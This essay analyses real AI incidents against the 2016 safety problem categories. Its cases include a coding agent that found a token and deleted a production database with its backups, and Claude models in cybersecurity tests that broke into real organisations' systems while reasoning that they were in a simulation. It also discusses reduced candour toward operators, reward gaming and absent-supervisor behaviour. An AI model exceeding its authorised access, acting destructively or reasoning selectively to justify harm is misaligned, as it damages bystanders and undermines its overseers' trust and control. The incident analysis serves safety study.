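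The missing confirmation step resembles an oversight failure but does not meet the strict definition, because a confirmation prompt takes too little effort. A prompt might not have helped either, because an agent that has decided to delete a volume can answer "yes" as easily as it can send the original request. To work as oversight, the confirmation would have to reach a person or require something the agent could not find in a file.

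If Railway had kept the backups elsewhere, the agent would still have deleted the database, but PocketOS could have quickly restored a recent copy. Instead, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the company had to work through the weekend from a three-month-old copy that lacked recent reservations and customer signups. Railway later restored the missing data from off-site disaster backups. A coder has to decide whether the incident is the deletion or the interruption to PocketOS's customers because, unlike the other factors, the way Railway stored the backups caused only the interruption.

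The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, wrongly states that the agent deleted "all backups". Crane's narrower claim concerned volume-level backups. At least two other copies survived, the old one that PocketOS fell back on and the one Railway used to restore the data.

### Four descriptions of a routine task

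Accounts of the PocketOS deletion agree that the agent's task was routine, but they differ on how it led to the deletion. The OECD summary attributes it to a misinterpretation of the task. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, writes that the agent "independently chose" to fix an issue by wiping the data, without human approval. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. The post on bubbles.town places the task in staging.

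These differences affect which category fits the incident. If the agent misunderstood its instructions, a reviewer might choose distributional shift. If it understood them and added a destructive step nobody had requested, negative side effects fits better. If PocketOS knowingly set an agent to work on its live systems, the most important decision was the company's, and none of the five problems covers that decision.

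The accounts are partly compatible. An agent can have a task in staging and still have access to production, and TechSpot may be describing the agent's access rather than its task. But TechSpot also writes that PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access, which sounds like the company granted it, whereas in the bubbles.town version the agent gained that access partway through by finding a token.

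The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* supports the second version. It reports that the agent found a token and that PocketOS had not realised the token would allow that kind of access. The staging account is therefore more likely to be right, and it also explains more of the sequence. The misinterpretation in the OECD summary has the least support, since the more detailed accounts describe the agent meeting an obstacle and handling it badly, and none mentions a misunderstood instruction. However, all of these versions rely heavily on Crane, who relied partly on the agent.

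### The confession as evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. Crane's title calls the answer a confession, and the Euronews headline on Farrant's article calls it an apology. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

The caution is justified because a language model produces such an answer by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation so far. That conversation includes the commands it ran, perhaps some of the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and a user asking what went wrong, but no record of the computation that led to the deletion. A fresh copy of the model could probably write much the same confession if it were given the same log and told that the actions were its own.

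An admission that the agent broke a rule is easy to misread for the same reason. It shows that the model can match an action to a rule when asked, but not whether the rule had any influence at the moment of the deletion. The agent might have considered the rule and overridden it, or the rule might have had no effect until Crane's question made it relevant. The confession would read the same in either case, but the two cases suggest different remedies.

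The confession also emphasises the agent's part in the incident because of the question that prompted it. An agent asked why it deleted a database will explain its own conduct, and is less likely to mention the token's excessive authority or the location of the backups. Crane, who had a wider view, used the post's subtitle to blame Railway and the AI industry as well as the agent, and accused the industry of advertising safety before delivering it.

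None of this makes the confession worthless, because parts of it are open to checking. Railway's logs should show which token made the call and which volume it deleted. The record of the session should show which file the agent opened to find the token. An investigator can treat the confession as a list of leads and confirm them one at a time, which is a sensible precaution given that Replit's agent confessed to destroying backups that still existed. (Researchers have also measured how often agents misreport their actions in controlled settings.)

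The guess about scope is harder to confirm. A log of the deletion would look the same whether the agent believed the volume belonged to staging, suspected it did not, or never considered the question. Yet the agent's belief is the fact a coder most needs to choose between side effects, exploration and distributional shift. As with Replit, the agent's reasoning from before the call would be better evidence.

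### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

Crane and the press agree that the agent's decision was one of the causes of the PocketOS incident. Amazon, however, denies that an agent's decision was one of the causes of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had deployed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds that a senior AWS employee described at least two production outages of this kind within a few months. One source told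 the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon disputed the report in a public statement on 20 February. The statement's opening, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, attributes the interruption to "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". Amazon described the interruption as brief. It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the report of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

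A spokesperson was more specific, telling The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

The employees and Amazon both describe an interruption in December that affected mainland China. Both also indicate that Kiro was in use at the time, since Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", as Engadget reports. Both describe a missing restraint. The employees say engineers did not intervene, while Amazon says a role had too many permissions, and these could easily be the same circumstance.

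The accounts differ on how serious the outage was, what caused it, and whether there was a second one. The evidence about a second outage is thin on both sides. Anonymous employees said there was one, and Amazon denied it outright. However, TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had added safeguards "following these events", though the plural may well be loose wording.

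Amazon's main argument about the cause is that the same misconfigured role could have led to the same problem with any developer tool, or with a manual action. A careless engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment, but that shows only that such an outage can happen without AI. The dispute is about whether AI contributed to this one. To settle that, an investigator would have to ask what a competent engineer with the same role would have done about the same fault. If most engineers would have tried a smaller repair, then Kiro's choice contributed to the outage, and the excess permission allowed that choice to do harm.

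The employees' account has the opposite weakness. Even if Kiro did decide to delete and recreate the environment, a role with narrower permissions would presumably have blocked the attempt, and the incident would not have become public. The outage may have required both the agent's bad plan and the permissions that allowed it.

If Kiro asks before acting by default, then either someone had configured it not to ask, or an engineer approved the deletion. The remark about resolving an issue "without intervention" suggests that someone had changed the setting, but the public accounts don't establish which happened. If an engineer did approve the deletion, the outage was partly a failure of review, because a person saw the plan and did not recognise the danger.

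The classification depends almost entirely on which account the coder accepts. If the employees are right, a coder could assign negative side effects on a loose reading, because the agent took down a working service while fixing something else. If Amazon is right, no category applies, because a badly configured role is an ordinary access control fault. Amazon's remedy fits both accounts, since it made peer review mandatory for production access, which guards against mistakes by engineers and agents alike. Amazon evidently considers this form of oversight practical, so the outage is a poor example of the 2016 paper's oversight problem.

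### The deleted season of The Challenge Sverige

A dispute in October 2026 was over whether an agent had done anything at all. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the entire second season of The Challenge Sverige, a reality competition for the broadcaster TV4, had disappeared a few weeks before its premiere on 22 November. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished episodes, and the agent had permanently deleted them.

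Other outlets picked up the story on the morning of 14 October, and their headlines gave different causes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), on the Swedish news site Omni, said in its headline that an AI agent had deleted a whole season, although the text attributes this to Aftonbladet's sources. Eight minutes later, the headline of Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), a story from the news agency TT, gave the cause as a technical breakdown. Both articles relied on Aftonbladet. A coder working from the headlines would have recorded the first as an AI incident and the second as a server fault.

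TV4's own position developed over the same day. The Russian-language report in The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the order of events:

1. A press officer said that the production had told TV4 of a technical failure, that the edited material was gone, and that the premiere would have to move to 2027. TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.
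2. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. Lindqvist added that most production companies now use AI in their work, and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived.
3. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to the "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

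Journalists drew different conclusions from these statements. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought they did not rule out AI involvement, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* agreed. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a more direct denial from Lindqvist, "It is not true", and notes that TV4's own news department at first repeated the claim about the agent.

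The phrase "human factor, not AI" most naturally means that a person deleted the files. It could also mean that an employee gave a mistaken instruction to an AI tool, which carried it out. Lindqvist had earlier denied only that an agent acted independently, which is consistent with this reading. Conceivably, an agent deleted the files unprompted and TV4 regards Mastiff's decision to give it access as the human error, but this would contradict Lindqvist.

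Only the last of these possibilities would make the loss the kind of agent failure that Aftonbladet's sources described. If an employee told a tool to delete the wrong folder, a coder who treats the prompt as the objective would have to ask whether the tool did exactly what the prompt specified. If it did, the error was in the instruction. If no AI tool was involved, the incident doesn't belong in a collection of AI incidents, whatever category it resembles.

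Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. TV4 announced the result less than four hours after Omni's article appeared, although it may have begun investigating when Mastiff first reported the loss. A server log can quickly show which account deleted a file, but it may not show whether a person or an agent was using that account. Agents often work with an employee's credentials, as Kiro apparently did with an engineer's role.

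TV4's finding still deserves more weight than the original claim about the agent. TV4 had reason to find out what happened and dealt directly with Mastiff, while Aftonbladet did not identify the sources of the claim. Until TV4 or Mastiff publishes more, it is sensible to record AI involvement as disputed and leave the incident out of any count of agent failures. The headlines make that harder. Tom's Hardware reported TV4's finding in the body of its article, but stated in the headline and opening sentence that an agent deleted the show.

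### Choosing one link

If a database allows only one cause per incident, a coder has to choose one for PocketOS. Asking which factors were necessary for the deletion would rule out background details but wouldn't identify a single cause, because nearly all the factors that led to it were necessary. Without the credential mismatch, the agent would have had nothing to repair. If the token had worked only for web domains, the agent's request would have failed. If the agent had checked what the volume contained, it would presumably have stopped.

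Other rules do lead coders to a single link in the causal chain, but not to the same one. A coder who chooses the last decision before the harm will name the agent's call to Railway. One who looks for the easiest fix will probably name the token's permissions. A coder who looks for the most abnormal link will choose the domain token's ability to delete a production database if they expect agents to make mistakes, or the agent's search through unrelated files if they expect a tool to stay within its task.

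Each of these rules is reasonable for its own purpose. A cloud company deciding what to repair should look for easy fixes, and a model developer should look at what the model did. But if a database stores a label without the rule that produced it, the label looks like a finding about the incident alone, though it also reflects what the coder was looking for. Coding each link separately avoids this but makes the record longer. If a database allows only one label, its maintainers can at least publish the rule coders use to choose it.

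The parties also have an interest in which cause is treated as the main one. Blaming the agent for the PocketOS deletion draws attention away from PocketOS, which kept a powerful token in a file and whose latest separate backup was three months old. Crane's subtitle mentions neither fact. If the main cause was an interface that deletes volumes without confirmation, Railway takes the criticism and Cursor and Anthropic avoid most of it. If it was the stray token, the criticism shifts to PocketOS, which benefits all three suppliers.

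Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that leaves the tool blameless. The explanation still reflects badly on Amazon, which sells cloud infrastructure and is admitting that its access controls failed and that an engineer was at fault. Employees who feared blame for the outage, or who thought Amazon was adopting AI tools too quickly, would have reasons to prefer the other account. The Financial Times did not name its sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had either motive.

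In the television case, "technical breakdown" suits Mastiff because it blames nobody, and "human factor at Mastiff" suits TV4 because it places the error with a contractor. News sites benefit from attributing the deletion to an AI agent, which makes a better story than a failed backup. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make the accounts false, and Amazon and TV4 may both be right.

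Analysts who use the 2016 list also have an interest in how causes are assigned. For those who want to show that the paper anticipated the failures of present-day agents, an incident is a useful example only if its main cause is the agent's decision rather than an access token, a permissions role or a backup.

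## Uber, Tesla and Watson: an earlier attempt to map real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2023) was an early attempt to match real failures to the five categories from 2016. Its examples include two fatal crashes of partly automated cars, in 2016 and 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, examined the vehicles and their data, so readers can compare a crash's category with the official finding about its cause. The crashes are better documented than the PocketOS and Amazon incidents, where people with a stake in the outcome supplied much of the evidence about what went wrong.

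Raji and Dobbe, both then at New York University's AI Now Institute, most likely wrote the study in early 2020, before companies were selling agents built on language models. The preprint is dated 2023, but the newest works it cites are from January 2020, and a catalogue record describes the paper as published at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Raji and Dobbe took the definitions of three of the five problems, found a real case that fitted each, and asked what the definition left out. They used the Uber and Tesla crashes for safe exploration, a privacy lawsuit over the Netflix Prize for negative side effects, and IBM Watson's cancer tool for scalable oversight. They chose no case for reward hacking or distributional shift and don't explain why.

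### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe classify the crash under safe exploration because Uber was running an unfinished system on public roads to collect the data needed to improve it.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried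 that the car would react violently to false alarms and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe wrongly state that the safety culture was itself the official cause, an understandable mistake because the investigation concentrated on it. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the organisation, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver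 in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

The crash probably doesn't meet the 2016 definition of unsafe exploration, which requires an action that helps the system learn about its environment. Nothing in the NTSB's timeline resembles such an action. The car was following its planned route and failed to predict where a pedestrian was going. It also ran the same software release as Uber's other Volvos, which suggests that it was not adjusting itself as it drove. Uber put cars on the road to learn from what happened, but that was exploration by the company rather than by the car. The records are good enough to support a strict verdict of "probably no" for this category, whereas the verdict for Replit was "not shown".

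A loose reading still highlights that Uber exposed people, without their consent, to an experimental system that was expected to fail. The NTSB similarly argued that because failures are normal in a developmental system, the danger depends on what else is in place to catch them. Uber had removed some of those safeguards. It had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

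A coder who records only "safe exploration" leaves out these facts, although they are the ones for which the NTSB had evidence that the outcome could have been different. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle.

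In their 2016 discussion of exploration, Amodei and colleagues describe a similar safeguard, a fixed collision-avoidance routine that overrides a robot helicopter's learned behaviour when it gets too close to the ground. Volvo's braking could have served the same purpose in Tempe. As with Replit's separated databases, though, we can't infer the cause of the incident from this similarity.

Other headings fit about as well as safe exploration. The software could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk, which suggests distributional shift. However, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, so the situation was hardly new to the company. Scalable oversight fits loosely, because the person supervising the system was distracted, but not strictly, because Uber already had the recordings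 and could have checked them more often. The delay in braking could even count as a badly specified objective, since it traded some safety for fewer false alarms, although engineers chose it deliberately.

### The Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, drove under a truck that was turning across its path. The car's driver died. Tesla's Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, was switched on. (The crash happened the month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so the paper could not have predicted it.)

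NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was in use, it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Raji and Dobbe report the overreliance but leave out the truck driver. They also describe the car driver as terrified and unprepared to act, whereas the NTSB found no sign that he was aware of the danger.

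Safe exploration fits this crash less well than it fits Uber's. Raji and Dobbe argue that Tesla's customers are in effect beta testers, because Tesla uses data from their cars to train new models. That is a reasonable criticism of how Tesla develops its product, but it isn't evidence that Autopilot did anything on the day of the crash to learn from the result.

Distributional shift is a closer match. Tesla's manual said Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the driver was using it on a highway where trucks could turn across traffic. Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing vehicles. A strict coder might still hesitate, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes distributional shift as a difference between training and use, whereas this was a design limit that Tesla had partly described in its manual.

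Even so, the NTSB recommended a remedy close to the caution that Amodei and colleagues wanted from a system outside its training distribution. It asked manufacturers to restrict vehicle automation systems to the conditions they were designed for, and noted that cars could already assess whether a route was suitable. After another Tesla drove under a truck at Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB listed the company's failure to impose this restriction among the contributing causes. Someone who had classified the Williston crash as a safe exploration problem would have had less reason to look for that remedy.

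### Netflix and Watson

For the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its film recommendations, Netflix released records of its subscribers' ratings. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private information. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a side effect because Netflix gained accuracy in a way that harmed its subscribers. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues gives some basis for this, since it describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harm to other people.

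The category doesn't strictly apply, because the harm came from the decision by Netflix's staff to publish data and didn't require a recommendation system to do anything. Raji and Dobbe acknowledge that they are going beyond the usual framing, and they also include the energy used in training, poorly paid data labelling, and the collection of millions of faces for facial recognition. These harms are real, but a category that covers all of them no longer separates a robot that breaks a vase from a company that pays low wages.

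Their more serious objection concerns intent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident by what the designer had in mind, so the harm has to be unexpected. Raji and Dobbe point out that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because it falls on people with little influence. If Netflix understood the risk to its subscribers and judged it worth taking, the exposure was not an accident under that definition, and none of the five headings applies.

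The Watson case concerns the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for recommending cancer treatments. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy law made patient records inaccessible, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. They classify this under scalable oversight because a convenient substitute replaced what doctors cared about.

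The resemblance is real, but the obstacle was a legal limit on access to data rather than the cost of evaluation. Relaxing the law or obtaining patients' consent might have removed the obstacle without better oversight methods.

Raji and Dobbe's main example of Watson's weakness fits distributional shift at least as well. In 2018, regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, based on evidence from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Amodei and colleagues illustrate distributional shift with a confidently wrong medical diagnosis, and advice that has fallen behind medical practice is a similar failure. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down "as a result", but the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017, so the drug cannot have been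 the reason. They also say that no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. If so, the product failed without harming any patient, and most databases would not count it as an incident.

### What hand-picked cases can establish

Raji and Dobbe looked for cases that fitted their chosen categories, so their study shows that each of those categories can describe a real event, but not how common each type of failure is. To measure that, they would have needed to sample incidents first and then check each one against all five problems. This would also have shown that more than one category can fit the same incident, since distributional shift is a plausible label for both the Tesla crash and Watson.

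Fitting an incident to a category also doesn't show that the category explains the harm. The NTSB came much closer to an explanation in its reports by considering what would have happened if the operator had been watching or the Volvo's automatic braking had been on. Raji and Dobbe make no comparable argument about exploration, and it is hard to see what alternative they could compare the crash with. Uber could have avoided it by not testing on public roads, but that is true of every crash in a road test.

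The selection is less of a problem for Raji and Dobbe's conclusion that the 2016 vocabulary describes part of what goes wrong but misses the engineering practices and institutions that let it happen. Choosing favourable cases strengthens this argument, because a vocabulary that leaves out important causes even in cases selected to fit it will probably leave them out elsewhere. However, these were prominent failures of large organisations, and several had already led to investigations into how those organisations behaved. A sample of obscure software bugs might have revealed fewer institutional causes.

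Raji and Dobbe ask researchers to study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in theoretical design, to test their lists of safety problems against real cases, and to consult the people a system affects. They conclude that the reported cause of a failure is hardly ever a technological malfunction, and is instead a failed interaction between systems, users and institutions.

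The crash reports support only part of this. The NTSB placed people and organisations at the centre of both probable causes, but it also found problems with the technology. Uber's software lost track of Herzberg's movements each time it reclassified her, and Tesla's steering-wheel force sensing was an ineffective way to check that the driver was paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to retain an object's history, allow for jaywalking and brake even when it could not avoid a collision. The NTSB thought some of Uber's changes could have altered the outcome. The technical and institutional causes were connected, since a company with better risk assessment would presumably have noticed that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

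"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already replies to the broader complaint: it supports work on economics and policy but leaves that work outside its scope. Raji and Dobbe seem to recognise this limit. When they quote the paper's plan to classify problems by where "in the process" things went wrong, they insert "technical AI design" in brackets before "process".

This is a good defence of the 2016 paper, which never offered a complete theory of accidents. But it doesn't help an analyst who uses the list to classify incidents, because the analyst has to account for all the causes, including the distracted operator and the disabled brakes. With only five technical headings, the analyst has to leave those causes out or put them under a heading that doesn't fit.

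### The 2017 regrouping

Technical researchers had also begun to revise the list within 18 months of its publication. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced simple test environments for eight safety problems, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each environment has an observed reward (R) and a hidden performance score (R\*), both of which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* later reused. An environment poses a specification problem if the two scores differ and a robustness problem if they are identical, in which case the agent has the right goal but something makes it hard to achieve.

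| 2016 problem | Place in the 2017 scheme | What the environment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Specification | Whether an agent heading for a goal avoids pushing a box to where it cannot be moved back |
| Reward hacking | Specification, renamed "reward gaming" | Whether a boat completes laps or collects the same reward by going back and forth over one tile |
| Scalable oversight | Omitted | None |
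| Safe exploration | Robustness | Whether a robot keeps out of the water while it is still learning its way around an island |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | Whether an agent can cross a lava lake after the bridge has moved by one cell |

Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because it was hard to build as a grid world, and they stress that they did not consider it unimportant. They added four problems. Two concern specification: whether an agent accepts interruption, and whether it behaves the same when its supervisor is absent. The other two concern robustness to adversaries and to the agent's self-modification.

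The division matters in practice because it separates problems an agent has an incentive to overcome from those it does not. An agent that becomes more robust will usually earn more reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. When Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning agents, both earned high rewards in the side effects and reward gaming environments but scored poorly on R\*. In the island environment, both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning to reach the goal.

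The island environment also uses a slightly different definition of safe exploration. The 2016 definition concerns actions that help a system learn, but Leike and colleagues ask whether an agent respects safety limits during its learning period, whatever the purpose of each action. The Uber crash fits the second definition better because it happened while the system was under development. Two coders could therefore disagree about the crash just because they took their definitions from different papers.

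The newer terms easily change meaning in use. Raji and Dobbe, for example, compare Uber's distracted operator to the "absent supervisor" problem. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, that problem concerns an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching, as some diesel cars did when they detected an emissions test. The NTSB did not report this in Uber's car, whose behaviour did not depend on where the operator was looking.

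By 2019 the scheme had a third category, "assurance", which roughly means monitoring and controlling a system in operation. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for a 2019 ICLR workshop, includes it and credits the three-part division to a 2018 work by Ortega and colleagues. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, places fairness under specification alongside side effects and reward hacking, although the 2016 paper had treated fairness as a separate subject. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* still used the division between specification and robustness in 2026.

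The Uber crash would still be hard to classify with fewer categories. The software's failure to predict Herzberg's path looks like a robustness problem, while the one-second delay in braking is closer to a specification problem, because Uber's engineers had designed the car to wait.

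## Cybersecurity tests of 2026: incidents with full transcripts

The NTSB could reconstruct what Uber's car detected and when, but had no written account of why the car acted as it did. Language-model agents usually write out some of their reasoning as they work. A full transcript contains that reasoning along with the prompt, the agent's actions and their results. Outsiders lacked this kind of evidence for Replit and PocketOS, but investigators had it for two sets of incidents in 2026, in which agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into real organisations' systems.

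### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed.

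The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment gave them access. The prompts didn't say which systems the exercise covered.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
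| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and downloaded and altered user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abort the task, and broke into an outside system when the abort command failed | Part of the exercise |

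Anthropic classified the first three incidents in two different ways within six weeks. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a test). It said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. TechSpot reported an intermediate position, in which the company blamed a "failure of operational security" but also said its models were not "perfectly aligned".

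In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew the July reading and judged the behaviour misaligned in two respects. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

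The change came from further analysis, including experiments on the transcripts. The company already had the transcripts of all three incidents in July, so missing records cannot explain it.

### Why Anthropic changed its reading

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

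This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw none of the preceding context. That context included the operator's assurance that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real network.

Two other results are harder to explain this way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, but in only about 15% by its 250th action, although it had seen more of the real internet by then. It also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% of answers instead of 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, although the change of audience gave it no evidence about whether the network was real.

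To test for recklessness, Anthropic rewound the transcripts, edited the evidence and let the models continue. When it strengthened the signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route to publication only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

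Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of answers it said that its target was a real company, and in 75% it said that it had permission to be there. Extra evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice denying access cut the rate at which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

The experiments also weakened the most encouraging finding of the July post, that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Even a complete transcript records only one run, so it can mislead readers about how likely a model was to act as it did.

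Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence of their actions, evade oversight or pursue goals beyond the exercise. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 hid its doubts. The private-note result suggests that it was less candid with operators, though Anthropic considers the effect small and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false explanations.

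### The Claude incidents under the 2016 headings

The evidence for distributional shift is much better than it was for Replit, because the developer has described the training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may make its models more inclined to conclude that they are in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts because its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the surroundings in those episodes, but the same habit is dangerous on the real internet.

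The strict reading also requires that the difference from training caused the error, and here the models diverge. The internal research model backed off in every replay in which Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, so its false belief probably did matter. The case is weaker for Mythos 5, which kept going as the signs of a real network grew stronger. It is weaker still for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real. (Training might have taught Opus 4.7 that any system it can reach is fair game, but that is a guess.)

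The harm Mythos 5 did to the 15 outside systems looks like a typical side effect. The model was trying to reach a fictional company, and the package also ran on other people's machines. The Opus 4.7 incident fits less well because the model deliberately attacked the real company, having mistaken it for the target.

Under the strict reading, the verdict on Mythos 5 depends on what counts as the objective. Replit's customer had forbidden the agent to change anything without permission, whereas Anthropic's prompts placed no limits on where to look for the flag. A coder who treats the prompt as the objective can answer "yes", since the prompt gave no weight to bystanders, but one who requires evidence about the training reward has to answer "not shown", even after reading the full transcript.

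The transcripts are mostly enough to decide whether these incidents fall under safe exploration. Mythos 5 wrote that it wanted to publish the package to get the target to run its code. The upload was therefore an attack rather than an experiment, and the strict verdict is "no". The internal research model did explore when it lost its target and scanned roughly 9,000 others, according to Anthropic's July post. A strict coder could reasonably count that scan, but the break-in that followed was an attempt to get the flag.

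Scalable oversight fits in one respect, because there were too many transcripts for any team of people to read. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the break-ins until the July review. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

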